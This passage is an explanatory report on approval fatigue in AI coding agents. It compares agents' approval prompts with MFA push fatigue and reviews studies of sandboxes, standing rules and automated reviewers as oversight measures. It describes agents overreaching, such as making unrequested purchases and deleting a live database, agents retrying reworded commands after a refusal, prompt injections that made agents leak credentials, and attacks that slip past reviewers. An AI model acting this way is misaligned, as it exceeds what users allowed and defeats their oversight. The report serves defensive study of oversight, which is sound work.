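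The Board also advised organizations to require a new phishing-resistant check for each sensitive transaction, such as opening a sensitive customer record. This is a form of per-action approval for a narrow class of actions. The check can establish who is acting, but not whether that person has thought about the action.

### The attacks since 2023

Users kept accepting fraudulent push requests after one widely used app made number matching compulsory. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* reports that this was the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents Cisco's response team handled in the first quarter of 2024. The share among all attacks may differ, because the team sees only the incidents that clients bring to it, and failed attacks are less likely to be among them.

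Public counts for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, but the weakness persists in current products. *Broken Access* (2026) examined push approval with screen readers, which read the contents of a screen aloud to blind users. With Google's and Duo's systems, an attacker's request could displace the user's own if both were sent at the same time. Duo's request also lacked details about the attacker's device, so the two requests were nearly identical. A Microsoft design that required users to confirm a number and unlock their phone appeared more secure.

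### How far the comparison with agents goes

A login request that the user didn't start is a sign of attack, because the service sends it only after someone has entered her password. CISA therefore advises organizations to investigate requests that users deny. The user can simply refuse every request unless she is logging in, which doesn't require her to understand networks or judge a location.

An agent's user has no such rule, because the agent starts every prompt, including the harmless ones. She has asked it to do a task and expects it to request permission along the way. She is more like the participants who received an attacker's request alongside their own than someone who gets an unexpected prompt at midnight. The 68% figure is therefore a more relevant warning than the 1%, though neither predicts how often people would approve an agent's harmful action.

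An agent's user can also infer less from the number of requests. Fifty login requests in ten minutes almost certainly mean an attack, but fifty prompts from a coding agent may just mean it is working through a long task.

The comparison is strongest when an agent tries again after a refusal. An agent that may not run one command may propose another with the same effect, without any attacker being involved. Suppose it tries five versions of an unwanted action and the user has a 20% chance of approving each. If her answers are independent, the chance that at least one goes through is

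1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

In Claude Code, a plain refusal normally prevents such retries, but the agent can still retry if the user adds a comment to the refusal. A program can easily block an identical request, but to recognize a reworded one, it has to work out what the command would do.

The comparison also holds when an attacker hijacks an agent through prompt injection. The attacker may then be able to influence what the agent proposes and how often, and may need only one approval. He has an advantage over someone who has only a password, because his harmful request can appear among genuine ones from an agent the user trusts. But his control is less direct, since the model may not follow the planted instructions.

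Refusing an attacker's login request does the user no harm beyond the annoyance of more notifications, so designers can safely make such requests hard to approve. But making an agent's prompts hard to approve, or steering users towards refusing them, would mostly obstruct legitimate work.

Number matching doesn't transfer easily to agent approvals either. It works because a person who is really logging in can see a number that the victim of an attack can't. With an agent, the same program would display both the request and the number, so typing the number would show only that the user had read it, not that she had considered the action.

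Phishing-resistant keys work because software can check whether the right key is responding to the right website, but it can't check in the same way whether a user wants an agent to delete a particular folder.

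## How people respond to agents' approval prompts

Since early 2026, companies and researchers have published direct evidence on how people respond to agents' approval prompts. In the largest experiment, professional testers approved about six out of seven dangerous commands. Most testers did so even early in a session, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of their failure to reject these commands.

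### Approvals, rejected plans and prompts switched off

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. In August, it reported 97%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have improved and proposed fewer actions worth refusing, but we can't tell which from approval rates alone.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single actions, so they don't simply approve whatever the program shows them. A plan may be easier to judge than a shell command because it describes the work in ordinary language. But people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different database, and such a rejection doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

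Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

A standing rule can be as narrow as "npm test", but many are far broader. Anthropic gives a figure of 5% for users whose rules allow any shell command and another 43% for those whose rules allow any program in a language such as Python. It considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent, since a Python program can also delete files or send data. The announcement doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users, in which case nearly half had given the agent almost unlimited permission to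 run commands, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about a quarter had.

UpGuard, a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. It reported that one in five developers gave AI coding tools unrestricted access to their workstations (*1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access*, 2026). People who publish their settings may not be typical, and UpGuard has a commercial interest in security problems, but its figure is close to the lower reading of Anthropic's.

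These settings make the rise in approvals harder to explain. Standing rules mostly remove requests that users would have approved, so users should refuse a larger share of the remaining prompts, but the refusal rate fell. With these settings, much of Claude Code's use also no longer involves approving each action. Users who have switched prompts off can no longer tire of them, though fatigue may be why they switched them off.

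### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic measured the catch rate for its August announcement with planted prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the program never ran.

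The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Automated review, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
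| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the automated reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The reviewer alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added about half a percentage point. In practice they might add less, because people who know that software is also checking may pay less attention.

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that automated review blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the software seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

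### Fatigue and the low starting point

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is what approval fatigue predicts, and it can be compared with the decline among the students in the app-store experiment. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of refusal, the testers' fall was

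ln(0.17 / 0.83) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 1.36.

Over 50 prompts, this is about 0.027 per prompt, the same as for the students who saw static warnings. The exact match is partly coincidence, since "early" doesn't mean the first prompt and "50 or more" covers a range. Still, the figures don't clearly show that each prompt wears people down more when prompts come in quick succession than when warnings come five a day.

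The two groups started at very different levels, though. The students began by refusing 87% of the apps they were supposed to refuse, while the testers began by catching 17% of the dangerous commands. Even if the testers had kept up that rate, they would have caught only 17% overall instead of 13.6%.

Some testers may already have been used to approval prompts from earlier work with agents. Others may not have understood the command or may not have cared what happened in a test environment. The students, by contrast, had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse. Whatever the explanation, shorter sessions and more breaks would have recovered only a few percentage points.

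### Objections to the trial

Anthropic published the trial to support making automated review the default, and it has a commercial reason to want that change. It reports that business customers who use automated review complete about 25% more code changes. A company testing its own reviewer could also favor it, even unintentionally, by choosing the kinds of commands it already handles well. This conflict of interest is a good reason to want an independent replication, especially of the 89%, but it casts less doubt on the people's low score because the commands were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

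Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded the next day that confirmation fatigue is real and that automated review is better than constantly asking people. But he pointed out that the automated review still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also described an attack in which a malicious software package includes instructions for the agent to download some model files before running the tests, and the download command itself steals data. Such a command looks harmless, so people would probably catch it even less often than the commands in the trial.

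The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, since a command that wipes a folder may be harmless on a machine built for a study. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of the 910 approvals may therefore have been reasonable decisions rather than failures of attention. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more vigilant.

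The number of prompts may not fully explain the decline from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, the late group would contain more people who had never read them. The testers may also have been tired from the coding itself. The later commands probably weren't harder to recognize, because the automated reviewer did equally well on them. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers could randomly assign the dangerous command to, say, the fifth or fifty-fifth prompt and keep the rest of the work the same.

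The trial measured how typical users review prompts. Its average combines careful testers with those who weren't reading at all, so it doesn't show how well a careful person can review. It therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic, which conceded in March that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

### A simulated day with an overreaching assistant

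A smaller experiment from the same month had a very different result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

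Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. In the third, participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

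| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action. The 14.5-point gap between the rules and automated review was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan had recruited extra participants for the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

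The rules settled few decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Even for private information, where every action in the simulation was overreach, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Leaving the decision open was understandable, since they didn't know what would come up during the day. But participants then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group.

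The percentages below show how often people approved each overreaching action when they saw a prompt for it.

| Overreaching action | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
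| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The people most opposed to an action may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts in the last column. This can't be the whole explanation, because even with every "never" rule counted as a refusal, participants with rules approved 54% of all overreach, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already taken precautions, but Yan's experiment can't show why they approved more.

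Some participants also went against their own stated preferences. Before the task, Yan had asked everyone how an assistant should handle various situations. In the rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for a kind of overreach that they themselves had said the assistant should never commit. They may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case, or forgotten what they had said.

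### Why Yan's participants refused more than the testers

Under per-action approval, Yan's participants caught 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's trial. Session length explains little of the difference. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, but Anthropic's testers caught just 17% even early in their sessions.

The gap is more surprising because people should be more willing to refuse a clearly dangerous command than a $12 insurance policy. This assumes the testers believed the danger was real, and in a test environment they may not have.

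The prevalence effect could explain part of the gap, though Yan's data don't support this. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts under per-action approval, while each tester saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. But in the group with automated review, where overreach made up 70% of prompts, participants approved slightly more of it than those who saw every action, even though Yan had told them that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. The effect may still appear at much lower base rates, because both percentages are far higher than an ordinary user is likely to see.

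The wording probably mattered more. Yan described each action in a short sentence, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", and included any amount or recipient. People can judge such a request without the technical knowledge they would need for many shell commands.

Yan's participants also had nothing to do except supervise. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt on average, enough to read a sentence and briefly consider it. The instructions described their job as making decisions, "like supervising a new assistant". Questions beforehand had asked whether an assistant should buy extras or read private messages without being asked, so participants had already considered the kinds of overreach they were about to see. Anthropic's testers thought the study was about coding, and the prompts interrupted that work. No experiment has yet varied the wording and the person's role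 separately, but together they seem the most likely explanation.

The two catch rates also measure slightly different things. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, even if the participant welcomed it. Most people seem to have been happy for the assistant to call the airport. Excluding that call, the group asked to approve each action blocked 68% of the overreach.

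### Interrupting the agent instead of approving each step

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stopping it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how Claude Code users' habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (from when the agent starts working until it stops) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

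Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have shifted from approving each step to monitoring and intervening. If so, a user who skips approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. The company also mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed new users towards approvals. People who dislike working this way may also have stopped using the product before reaching 750 sessions.

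The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. Some of the increase may also come from switching off prompts, because users who no longer see them can't refuse an unwanted action and have to interrupt the agent instead.

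The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. Anthropic used its model to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented one.

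*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they intervene, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Monitoring therefore seems to help mainly to keep the work on course.

Unlike an approval prompt, an interruption may also come after the damage is done. A developer can undo a bad edit but can't call back an email. Irreversible actions may be fairly rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls from software built on its models. But to stop one, a user would have to be watching at exactly the right moment.

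### What developers say about their own reviewing

In a survey of developers by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. People could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the true figure is higher, since people may not notice or admit such a change.

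The interviews suggest several reasons for the decline. One developer worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and, the developer said, "So after that, I stopped caring." This sounds like habituation, or a sensible response to requests that had always been harmless. Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster, which is closer to Herley's argument about the effort of following security advice. A third, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, described reading nothing. Changing how the prompts look might help the first developer, but the other two would need fewer prompts or more time.

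Many developers say they check some requests more carefully than others. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. More than half (56%) said they would never give an agent full administrator rights. If people behave this way in practice, they may catch more of the obviously dangerous requests than their overall approval rate suggests.

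Wu and colleagues asked about seven kinds of action and found that 64% of developers often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Because skipping a review can be reasonable, Wu and colleagues treat these answers as reported habits, not mistakes.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful with approval prompts. Of those who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant. Developers can come back to code after it is written, but when they answer a prompt they have to predict the effects of an action that hasn't happened yet. Developers who inspected diffs, which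 show the lines an agent has changed, did review several kinds of risky action more closely.

Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review actions more closely either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. It doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, since those who give agents more freedom may be more likely to run into problems or hear about them. But it gives little reason to expect that warning developers about incidents would be enough to make them read approval prompts.

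Users may feel in control even when their oversight is failing. Although Yan's participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, the group with standing rules let through the most overreach. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, found something similar when people checked finished work. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The number of defects they found varied substantially between tasks, while their confidence hardly changed.

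## Ways of asking less often

Fewer prompts alone would not have made Anthropic's testers good reviewers. A designer who removes a prompt also needs another way to decide whether the agent may act. The main options are an enforced boundary, a rule, a prediction, an approved plan, a few well-timed checks and a second model. They differ in who decides, when, and on what information.

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "update our invoicing library and publish the new version". The agent edits the code, downloads newer versions of the packages the library relies on, runs the tests, deletes old files and uploads the result. If the developer has to approve each action, this takes forty prompts. Two of the actions are unwelcome. The agent deletes a folder of sample invoices that looks unused but has no other copy, and it uploads the library to a public site, although the company shares its code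 only on a private one.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox replaces many questions about single actions with one decision about where the agent may act. In the version Anthropic added to Claude Code in 2025, the operating system lets commands change files only inside the project's folder, and all internet traffic passes through a program that connects only to approved addresses. The user sees a prompt when the agent tries to cross either boundary. The limits also cover every program a command starts, so under them the altered test script from earlier could not have sent the developer's passwords to an unapproved address, even if she hadn't noticed the change.

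The two boundaries depend on each other. Without the network boundary, an agent that follows a prompt injection could send out any file it can read. Without the file boundary, it could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the original announcement, says the figure comes from use inside the company, so other users may see a different reduction. The same cut would leave the developer with six or seven prompts instead of forty. If the sandbox removed only harmless prompts, the share of harmful ones would rise from one in 2,000 to one in 320. At 15 seconds per prompt, she would then meet a harmful one every 80 minutes of reading on average, instead of every 8.3 hours.

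But some of the prompts that no longer appear would have been about harmful actions. The agent can delete the sample invoices without asking because they are inside the project's folder. The upload would normally trigger a prompt because it goes to a new address. However, if the project downloads its packages from the same public site, the developer has already approved that address, and the upload may go through unnoticed.

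Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which has to connect to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account through this permitted connection. Anthropic fixed the flaw by also checking whose account a request used. It now regards approving an address as permitting everything that can be done there.

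A sandbox's protection also depends on its settings. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. Narrower settings take effort, since users have to configure each new capability they want the agent to have.

Within its limits, though, a sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with hidden instructions to send out the employee's login credentials. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. An approval prompt might not have helped, because the employee believed the task was genuine. A sandbox that keeps the agent from reading the credentials or sending them out works even if the user has been fooled.

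### Standing rules

With standing rules, the user decides before she knows which actions the agent will propose. If she is a developer, she might allow the test command, require a prompt before publishing, and forbid the command that deletes folders. The prompt would give her a chance to notice the public address before the agent publishes.

The rule against deleting is less reliable. Rules for shell commands usually match the command's text, so a short Python program can delete a folder without using the forbidden command. Rules that allow every Python command, and therefore almost anything, also exist outside Claude Code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had such a rule for its coding agent, Codex. One settings file always allowed Codex to start a second copy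 of itself with the restrictions switched off.

When a Claude Code user turns on automated review, the program sets aside broad permission rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. The broad rules would otherwise let the commands most able to cause damage skip the reviewer.

Participants in Yan's experiment chose "ask" for most of their rules, which doesn't reduce the number of prompts. "Allow" rules do reduce it, but they tend to accumulate. Each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and little ever narrows it again, a problem Wang and colleagues call scope creep. Only two of the 21 agent systems they examined offered any way to shrink permissions.

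### Predicting the user's answer

Software could also learn a user's preferences from her earlier answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which of their data it could share with various tools. The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's answers from her own past decisions and those of people with similar preferences.

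The model was right 66.9% of the time when it had no history for a person. A history of one to four queries improved this by 10.8%, and overall accuracy was 85.1%. Accuracy reached 94.4% when the model answered only where it was confident, but it is unclear from the paper whether that was about three-quarters of the decisions or a quarter.

Participants' choices were easiest to predict where the stakes were low. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment and smart-home devices, compared with 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel.

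Accuracy here means agreement with the user, even when she is wrong. No participant gave appropriate permissions throughout, and when people wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. Approval fatigue makes this problem worse, since a program that approved everything would match the answers of Claude Code's users 97% of the time without blocking anything. To be useful as a safety check, a prediction model would have to learn from decisions that people had thought about.

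The experiment covered only data sharing, so it doesn't show how well a model would predict decisions about deleting or publishing. If the developer had approved ten uploads to the company's private site, a model might easily predict that she would approve an eleventh to a new address, unless it gave enough weight to the change of address.

### Approving a plan

An agent can describe the whole task first and ask for approval once. The user then decides while she is still thinking about what she wants, which may help explain why Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than individual actions.

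The developer's agent might propose a plan to update the packages, remove unused files, run the tests and publish version 2.0. She could read the whole plan and approve it without learning which files the agent considers unused or which site it will publish to. A more detailed plan would include these details, but it would take longer to read, and the agent may not know them until it has started work.

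The agent may also depart from the plan. If the tests fail, it has to do things the plan didn't mention. It can describe a step correctly and still carry it out wrongly. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise three existing agents. The most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and what it did. In one case, the agent listed a click on July 4th as the start of a trip, but the screen showed July 9th.

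A program could ask again whenever an action fell outside the approved plan. That would require deciding whether "remove unused files" covers the sample invoices, which a simple rule can't do.

Wang and colleagues suggest looking for ambiguities in the request before the work begins. If the agent asked "Should I publish to the public site or the private one?" at the start, that one question would prevent the wrong upload, and the developer couldn't answer it with a reflexive yes.

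### Timed checkpoints

A program can pause for a few checks during a task, instead of asking for approval once at the start or forty times along the way. Zhou and colleagues calculated where to put these checks so that the user spends as little time as possible.

Suppose an agent carries out each step correctly with probability p. The chance that it gets n steps right in a row is pⁿ. In one of their tasks, filling an online shopping cart, p was 0.875 and there were 8 steps, so the agent would finish without an error only

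0.875⁸ ≈ 34%

of the time. A user who checks only at the end will usually find a mistake, and the agent then has to redo everything from that step on. Each step took 20 seconds. If the mistake was in step 2, the agent would redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. Had the user checked after step 4, it would have redone three, which takes 60 seconds. The earlier check is worthwhile in this case if it takes her less than 80 seconds.

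The user doesn't know in advance where the first mistake will be, so the method weighs every possibility by its probability. For a check after step j, the expected time is

time to check + Σ P(first error at step m) × (time to find and correct it + time to redo steps m to j),

where the sum runs over all the steps since the last check. The method adds the expected time for the rest of the task, works backwards from the final step and chooses the schedule with the lowest total. Unreliable or slow steps lead to more frequent checks.

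To test the schedule, the researchers had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task with scheduled checks and with a single check at the end. Scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when it came late.

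Checks also became easier and took 38% less time on average, because people had to consider only the latest steps. This suggests that people may be more attentive in a few checks, each covering a short stretch of work, than in one long review.

The study compared a few checks with only one, so it doesn't show how much safety a user would lose by moving from per-action approval to checkpoints. Nearly all the trials contained a mistake, and the agent's error rates were high. If an agent rarely failed, the same calculation would schedule few checks before the end, because it is based only on time. But redoing a step can't recover a file if the agent has deleted the only copy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A mandatory check before publishing would let the developer stop the public upload, but the invoices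 would already be gone.

### Automated review

With automated review, each action still gets a separate decision, but a model makes it instead of the user. Whether the user has then consented to the actions the model allows is a question for theories of consent.

In Claude Code, actions such as reading files or editing code inside the project do not go to the reviewer, because they change nothing or are easy to inspect and undo. The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. As Anthropic described the system in March 2026, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain a prompt injection. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them.

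The reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and the model then reasons more carefully about whatever the filter blocks. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees, its 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
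| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but increases the number of harmful actions that get through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

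When an action is blocked, the agent normally receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, without a prompt to the user. The program asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. As a result, most of the remaining false alarms only make the agent try once more, without interrupting the user.

By August, Anthropic had given the reviewer more information, including whether the code repository receiving an upload is public, private or trusted. A similar check on the invoicing library could well stop the public upload. The deletion is harder to judge because the reviewer can't see that the folder is the only copy, although it can see that the developer never mentioned the invoices, which is a reason to block.

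Anthropic also compared automated review with manual approval in real use. Among the sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of those with automated review and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random. Developers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise its figure even if both modes were equally safe. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in each mode. The result agrees with Anthropic's trial of 1,053 testers but is weaker evidence.

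### Codex and attacks on reviewers

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is called Auto-review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that commands run without review if they can run inside a sandbox. When an action would go outside the sandbox, a second model approves or refuses it in the user's place. If it refuses, Codex is told to find a safer way or ask the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and refused 7. Codex found another way to proceed in 4 of the 7 refused cases, so users had to answer 3 questions instead of 720. In artificial tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions, which is close to Anthropic's result, though the two companies used different tests.

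For its August announcement, Anthropic paid the company Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injections. With automated review on, none of the 720 attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded, while 5.83% of those on OpenAI's model did. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so nearly all of that protection came from the models themselves. Automated review made more difference in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it.

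Testers have found ways to get harmful actions past both companies' reviewers, and neither company presents automated review as a guarantee. Anthropic reduced its reviewer's miss rate on a set of deliberately difficult attacks from 12% to 7% after testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety company.

### When the request leaves the limits unsaid

Independent researchers have reported much higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately unclear limits and found that 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits went ahead. Many of these were file edits, which the reviewer never saw.

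In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and with Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from certain experiments. She means only her own files but doesn't say so, and the agent proposes to delete a colleague's.

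The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. They also blocked some permitted actions, and their block rates for the two kinds did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The researchers then added a sentence to each request to state its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
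|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs slightly from the original results because the reviewers did not always give the same answer twice. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts.

Missing information caused most of the errors. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. More capable models did not solve the problem. Claude Code's miss rate fell sharply with a stronger model, but only because that model gave no verdict in the second stage, which the program treats as a block. Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate work with that model.

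These tests don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The researchers chose tasks with unclear limits, and the count for Claude Code rests on only 24 actions. They also took the added sentences from the answer key, so these were more complete than real users' instructions usually are. But people do write vague requests, and the results support Wang and colleagues' argument that some information can only come from the user. For example, the developer knows that "publish" means the private site, and if she says so at the start, a reviewer can enforce it forty times without fatigue.

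### What products use

Most products combine several of these designs. Of the 21 systems that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 16 let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and 14 supported rules. They found none that relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. This seems inconsistent with Claude Code's automated review, which Anthropic had described in March. Products have since moved further toward automated review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was at first the default only on certain Claude Code plans and is now the default on all of them.

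In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial agents often forced users to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that users could barely see or control. For example, when the researchers selected "Needs approval" in Anthropic's Claude chatbot, it still created an email draft without asking. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". None of the 21 proposals fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

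The table compares the designs. The error figures come from different tests, so they do not give a ranking.

| Design | Who decides, and when | Prompts removed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | User or company, when setting the boundary | 84% inside Anthropic | Damage inside the boundary, misuse of approved addresses |
| Standing rules | User, before the action is known | 39% in Yan's experiment | 60% of overreach in Yan's experiment |
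| Prediction | Software, from past answers | Not measured | 15% of predictions wrong, and the user's own mistakes repeated |
| Plan approval | User, before the work starts | Not measured | Vague steps, departures from the plan |
| Timed checkpoints | User, at scheduled points | Not measured against per-action approval | Irreversible harm between checks |
| Automated review, Claude Code | Model, before each reviewed action | No figure, but users see a prompt only after repeated blocks or if the agent asks | 17% of real overreach, 54% of out-of-scope actions when limits were unstated |
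| Automated review with sandbox, Codex | Model, when the agent leaves the sandbox | More than 99% of those left by the sandbox | 10% of artificial overreach, 93% of out-of-scope actions when limits were unstated |

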